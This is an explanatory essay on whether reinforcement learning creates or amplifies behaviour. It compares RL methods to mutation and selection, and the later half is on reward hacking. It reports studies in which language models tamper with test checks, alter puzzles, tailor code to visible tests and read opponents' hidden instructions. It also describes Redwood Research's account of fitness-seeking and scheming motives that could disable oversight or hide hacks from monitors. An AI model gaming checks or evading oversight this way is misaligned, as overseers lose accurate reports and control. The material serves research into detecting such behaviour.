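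A novelty reward resembles a form of selection more than mutation. Biologists call the equivalent process negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant does better when it is rare. This can maintain several variants in a population indefinitely without new mutation. The reward's usefulness depends on how the program measures difference. The model can earn the bonus by rephrasing method A if the program compares wording, or by making new kinds of mistakes if the program also rewards novelty in wrong answers.

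### Changes that the next model inherits

A mutation passes to offspring whether or not it is useful, but a chance token carries over to the next version of the model only if an update reinforces it. If a rollout contains an unusual step and every rollout in its group earns the same reward, the step has no effect on the GRPO update. If the rollout fails while others succeed, the update makes the step rarer. Even a successful step usually becomes only slightly more likely. In this respect, sampling is more like an animal trying out different behaviours during its life than a change in its genes.

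Sampling is also less blind than mutation. Copying errors in DNA occur regardless of whether they would be useful, while a language model's rare tokens come from probabilities learned from a huge amount of text, so a token with a probability of 1% is often a reasonable alternative. This helps when the model's probabilities are a good guide to what works, but it also means that sampling seldom produces something the model gives a very low probability, even if it would work.

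Changes to the weights are closer to mutations because the next model inherits them and they can affect every answer. The side effects of ordinary updates are such changes, but they are not random as mutations are, because they follow from the problems and rewards used in training.

#### Evolution strategies

Some methods change the weights at random on purpose. Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, can fine-tune a language model without calculating gradients. The program makes *N* copies of the model and adds random noise to the weights of each:

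w_i = w + s · ε_i

where *w* is the original set of weights, ε_i a random direction and *s* the size of the change. Each copy answers a set of problems and receives an average reward R_i. The program then moves the original weights by

α · (1/(N·s)) · Σ_i (R_i − mean reward) · ε_i

where α is the step size. Directions that raised the reward pull the weights towards them, and directions that lowered it push the weights away.

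The copies can answer without sampling, by always choosing the most likely token, in which case all the variety comes from differences in their weights. A small change in weights can alter many token choices at once, so a copy may solve a problem that the original model would almost never solve at any normal temperature. That success can then influence the next model. The method still gives no learning signal if every copy earns the same reward, and a change that helps with one problem may harm others.

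This is the nearest equivalent to mutation among the methods discussed here. It still differs from natural evolution because the program combines the results from all the copies, including the unsuccessful ones, into a single new model, whereas in a natural population a few successful individuals leave offspring.

#### Populations of training runs

In population-based training, several models train side by side, each with its own settings, such as a learning rate, a sampling temperature or an entropy coefficient. At intervals, the program replaces the runs that are doing badly with copies of the better ones. It then changes the copies' settings slightly at random, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

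Unlike a single run, this has a real population in which some members leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit both weights and settings with random changes. But those changes apply to the settings, while the models still learn their answers through ordinary training. A temperature of 0.85 is then one of the settings that mutate, and the factor of 0.8 or 1.2 determines the size of the mutation. This also fits Dalla Riva's account of selection among whole models better than a single GRPO run does.

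### Which parts of the comparison hold?

| Process | What it changes | Inherited without a reward? | Closest biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Token choices in a rollout | No | Trial and error during life |
| Entropy bonus | The objective | Not applicable; it adds its own pressure | Selection for variety |
| Higher clipping limit | The speed at which rewarded tokens spread | No | A looser limit on selection |
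| Novelty reward | The value of rare correct answers | No | Negative frequency-dependent selection |
| Evolution strategies | The weights of temporary copies | No; the program weights each change by reward | Mutation, followed by averaging |
| Population-based training | The settings of copied runs | Yes, if the run survives | Mutation of inherited settings |

Temperature resembles a mutation rate in that both can supply too little variety or too much, and long sequences tolerate less randomness than short ones. The comparison fails for inheritance, and it can mislead developers about how much a higher temperature can achieve. Suppose a solution needs five particular tokens, each with a probability of 1%. At temperature 1, the model samples all five about once in ten billion attempts. Raising the temperature to 1.2 improves this to about once in 230 million, but also causes more errors elsewhere.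 If training on easier problems raised each token's probability to 50%, the model would produce all five in about 3% of attempts at temperature 1.

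## Does the same hold for behaviour nobody wanted, such as reward hacking?

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, even if the designers would disapprove of it. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as weakening a test so that a faulty program passes.

If reinforcement learning could only amplify what a model already does, developers could sample many answers beforehand, look for unwanted behaviour, and learn roughly what the rewards might strengthen. Goals foreign to the model's training data would also be unlikely to appear.

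### Who argues something like this?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputes an argument for the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while the methods that keep them aligned with human aims stop working. People who expect this often point out that human evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who care about many other things. Pope replies that evolution shaped a learning process, and that each person then learns values afresh from their own experience. Prehistoric and modern people are therefore like separate training runs, not one trained model in a new setting.

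Pope argues that language models get their values and goals much more from their training data than from details such as their architecture. On this view, training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. Pope is describing what usually happens and doesn't claim that training can only amplify. Pope also accepts that indirect effects may be harder to predict, especially when developers train new models on the outputs of existing ones.

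Another argument compares training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Developers choose the training texts and rewards, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce, and breeding has produced dogs that rarely attack people. But this argument is more about control than foresight. Nobody examining the Illinois maize in 1896 would have found a plant with 32% protein in its grain, the level that breeding later produced.

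### Reward hacking with and without a seed

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with a program that checks the solution, and it can change both. It earns the reward if the check passes. A separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle. An answer that passes the check without solving that puzzle counts as a hack.

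They used GRPO to train eight models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Six got better at the puzzle without learning to hack, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did learn to hack. Each run drew at least 120,000 rollouts, enough to include a hack that was very rare at the start, so training may have amplified the behaviour rather than created it.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack only after it had been fine-tuned on examples that included some hacks. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and it sometimes tampered with the check when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the check, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples (fewer than 200) were hacks.

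| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks, then reinforcement learning |
| Hacking rate, always taking the likeliest token | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| Hacking rate at temperature 1 | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| What the hacks changed | The puzzle | Almost always the check |

The best evidence that the seeded hacks mattered is a control in which Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model then hardly ever hacked, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. Priming can therefore prepare a model for bad habits as well as useful ones.

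This result is only partly encouraging. A developer could have found and removed the cause by inspecting the fine-tuning data carefully, but would have seen very little hacking by only sampling answers from the fine-tuned model, because its hacking rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began. The seed also came from another model's outputs, a case in which Pope expected indirect effects to be less predictable.

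#### How much seeding did it take?

The same 1.2% had little effect on some models. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, although it took longest with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the 5% mixture and roughly 45–52% with the other two.

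The 5% mixture contained 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, yet it had a much larger effect on Llama-3.2-3B. The proportion of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number. Honest examples may also compete with hacks, because Qwen2.5-3B hacked less after fine-tuning on the 5% mixture than it did after reinforcement learning alone.

#### Did the hack keep its form?

On the puzzles, the seeded model hacked the way o4-mini did, by tampering with the check. The smaller model, which had no seed, instead changed the puzzle into one it could solve. The seed most likely determined the form of the hacks, but the comparison can't establish this because the two models differ in size as well as in training.

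The hacking took a different form on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that they had not used in training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These hacks typically tailored the program to the visible tests, so an auditor who looked only for tampering with the check would have missed them. The percentages are approximate because a language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

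### Forecasting when hacking will take over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict, before a training run starts, how reward hacking will develop. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on 992 programming problems with a known loophole.

The initial hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset, since a model that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach it. The onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with the same setup. More rollouts per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack, just as it is more likely to contain a rare correct solution.

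The SimHack simulator doesn't run a language model. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, and anything else. At each step it draws outcomes from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

S_new ∝ α · S_old + β

where S is the set of probabilities, and α and β depend on the outcomes drawn across the whole batch. The factor α multiplies existing probabilities, as selection does. The term β can raise the probability of hacking on a problem where it was almost zero, because of what happened on other problems. The simulator therefore includes the side effects of shared weights that the formula for selection leaves out.

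Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight training recipes on the larger one. The average error was 11.3%, and the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict another five, which gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, perhaps because hacking never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

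Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. It tended to begin earlier when training started with easy problems. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

These results show that developers can forecast some unwanted behaviour, but only with a lot of preparation. SimHack needs previous training runs on the same problems and a way to detect the hack, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has thought of. It also needs about 1,000 answers per problem from the starting model, or about a million in total, while an average training run in the study used only about 60,000 rollouts.

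### Behaviour too rare for an audit

In a long training run, the audit is likely to be the smaller sample. Suppose a model hacks once in 100,000 answers. The chance that an audit of 10,000 answers misses the behaviour is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. If the rate stays the same, a million training rollouts will contain ten hacks on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. An audit would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding a single hack.

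Ten hacks may not be enough for the behaviour to become dominant. With 256 rollouts per update, a hack would appear about once every 390 updates, and its effect would depend on the other rollouts in its group. GRPO doesn't reinforce the hack if they all solve the problem honestly, and reinforces it most strongly if they all fail, which is most likely on problems that the model can't yet solve.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding a hack by testing situations in which hacking is more likely. If harder problems raised the rate to one in 10,000, the same audit would find a hack 63% of the time. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted loopholes in text-based games and used a program to record when language models exploited them. Most of the models hacked more as the games became harder.

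But how often a model exploited one loophole did not predict how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, yet it exploited a planted bug in 28% of sessions. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of sessions but tried to change them in only about 6%. In sessions of ten consecutive games, models often began hacking only after several games, so an audit of single games could have missed it. Roth and colleagues ran only five sessions per game to compare loopholes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

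Developers can also look for hacks during training, when a rare behaviour has had more chances to appear. In *Countdown-Code*, reducing the reward for detected hacks brought the 7-billion-parameter model's hacking rate below 20%, while its honest performance kept improving. Tampering was easy to detect there because it required changing a file. Deng and colleagues warn that, in other settings, adding a monitor to the reward can teach a model to hide its hacks.

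### Harmless skills in a harmful combination

Auditors may see every part of a harmful behaviour and find nothing wrong with any of them. Reading files, spotting a weakness in a test, editing code and reporting success are all normal parts of programming. Suppose a hack requires four steps like these, and the model takes each one independently 5% of the time. It will produce the complete hack about once in 160,000 answers, so an audit of 10,000 answers has a 94% chance of missing it. If training raises the probability of each step to 60%, the complete hack will appear in about 13% of answers.

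Like the calculation for long correct solutions, this one assumes that the steps are independent. It probably overstates the danger when the training tasks reward only legitimate behaviour, because a model can learn when a step is appropriate as well as how to perform it. If the reward also favours the harmful combination, there is less reason to expect the model to avoid it.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

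Even a complete record of what a model does might not show its motives. The behavioural selection model is an attempt to reason about those motives. *Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, uses it to examine which motives training is likely to favour.

In this model, selection acts on "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's processing that drive its actions. A pattern leads to actions, some actions earn rewards, and the updates strengthen the patterns behind them. The patterns that gain most in this way will have the most influence on the model after deployment. The question is therefore which motives lead to actions that cause their own selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds:

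| Kind of motive | Why it leads to hacking in training | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The model wants reward, or something else close to being selected | It may look for new ways to get what it wants |
| Scheming | The model wants to get through training so that it can pursue a long-term goal | It may try to gain power or disable oversight |
| A kludge (a patchwork of narrower motives) | The model has a set of habits that earned reward | It is less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently |

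If all three produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, reward alone doesn't determine which one develops. Redwood Research calls the other factors "implicit priors". Simplicity may be one, since a single goal that applies everywhere may be easier to learn than many separate habits. A schemer must also work out that getting selected serves its long-term goal. That extra reasoning may never improve its behaviour in training, so it could fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

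Varied training tasks may also favour general motives. Suppose a model trains on 100 tasks, each with a different loophole. A habit that exploits one loophole earns reward on only one task, while a general tendency to seek reward could earn it on all 100. *Physics of RL* formalises this idea. It depends on whether what the model learns from one task carries over to the others.

When two answers earn the same reward, ordinary training tends to favour the one that is already more common. The same may be true of motives, in which case an unwanted motive that is rare in the base model would start at a disadvantage. But researchers can't count motives the way they count answers. Pretraining data also contains many descriptions of people who cheat, flatter and scheme, so these motives are hardly new to the base model.

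In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues compared two models that behaved similarly in training but very differently afterwards. They told one model about the loophole during training, and it exploited the loophole almost every time. When they removed that instruction for testing, it almost stopped hacking. The other model, which had learned to hack without the instruction, did so in 96% of its test answers. We can't tell either model's motive from this experiment, but the hacking rate during training is not enough to predict what a model will do later.

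Asking a model for its reasons may not settle the matter either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained on rules with different motivations. When researchers asked the models to explain choices such as recommending an American company, each gave reasons that matched the motivation it had learned: one cited its rules and another cited benefits to the United States. These explanations could reflect the models' actual motives, or the models could just have learned to give them.

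Audits can change which motives survive training. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully give a model control of its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about immediate reward should do so if it believes the offer. But if developers repeatedly train away the behaviour these tests reveal, they may select for a model that disbelieves the offer, or for one that gives up immediate reward to reach deployment.

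Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which could be the main source of an AI system's motives. Motives may also change after deployment, particularly if systems can remember past work, communicate with one another and continue learning. An audit before training could not detect those changes.
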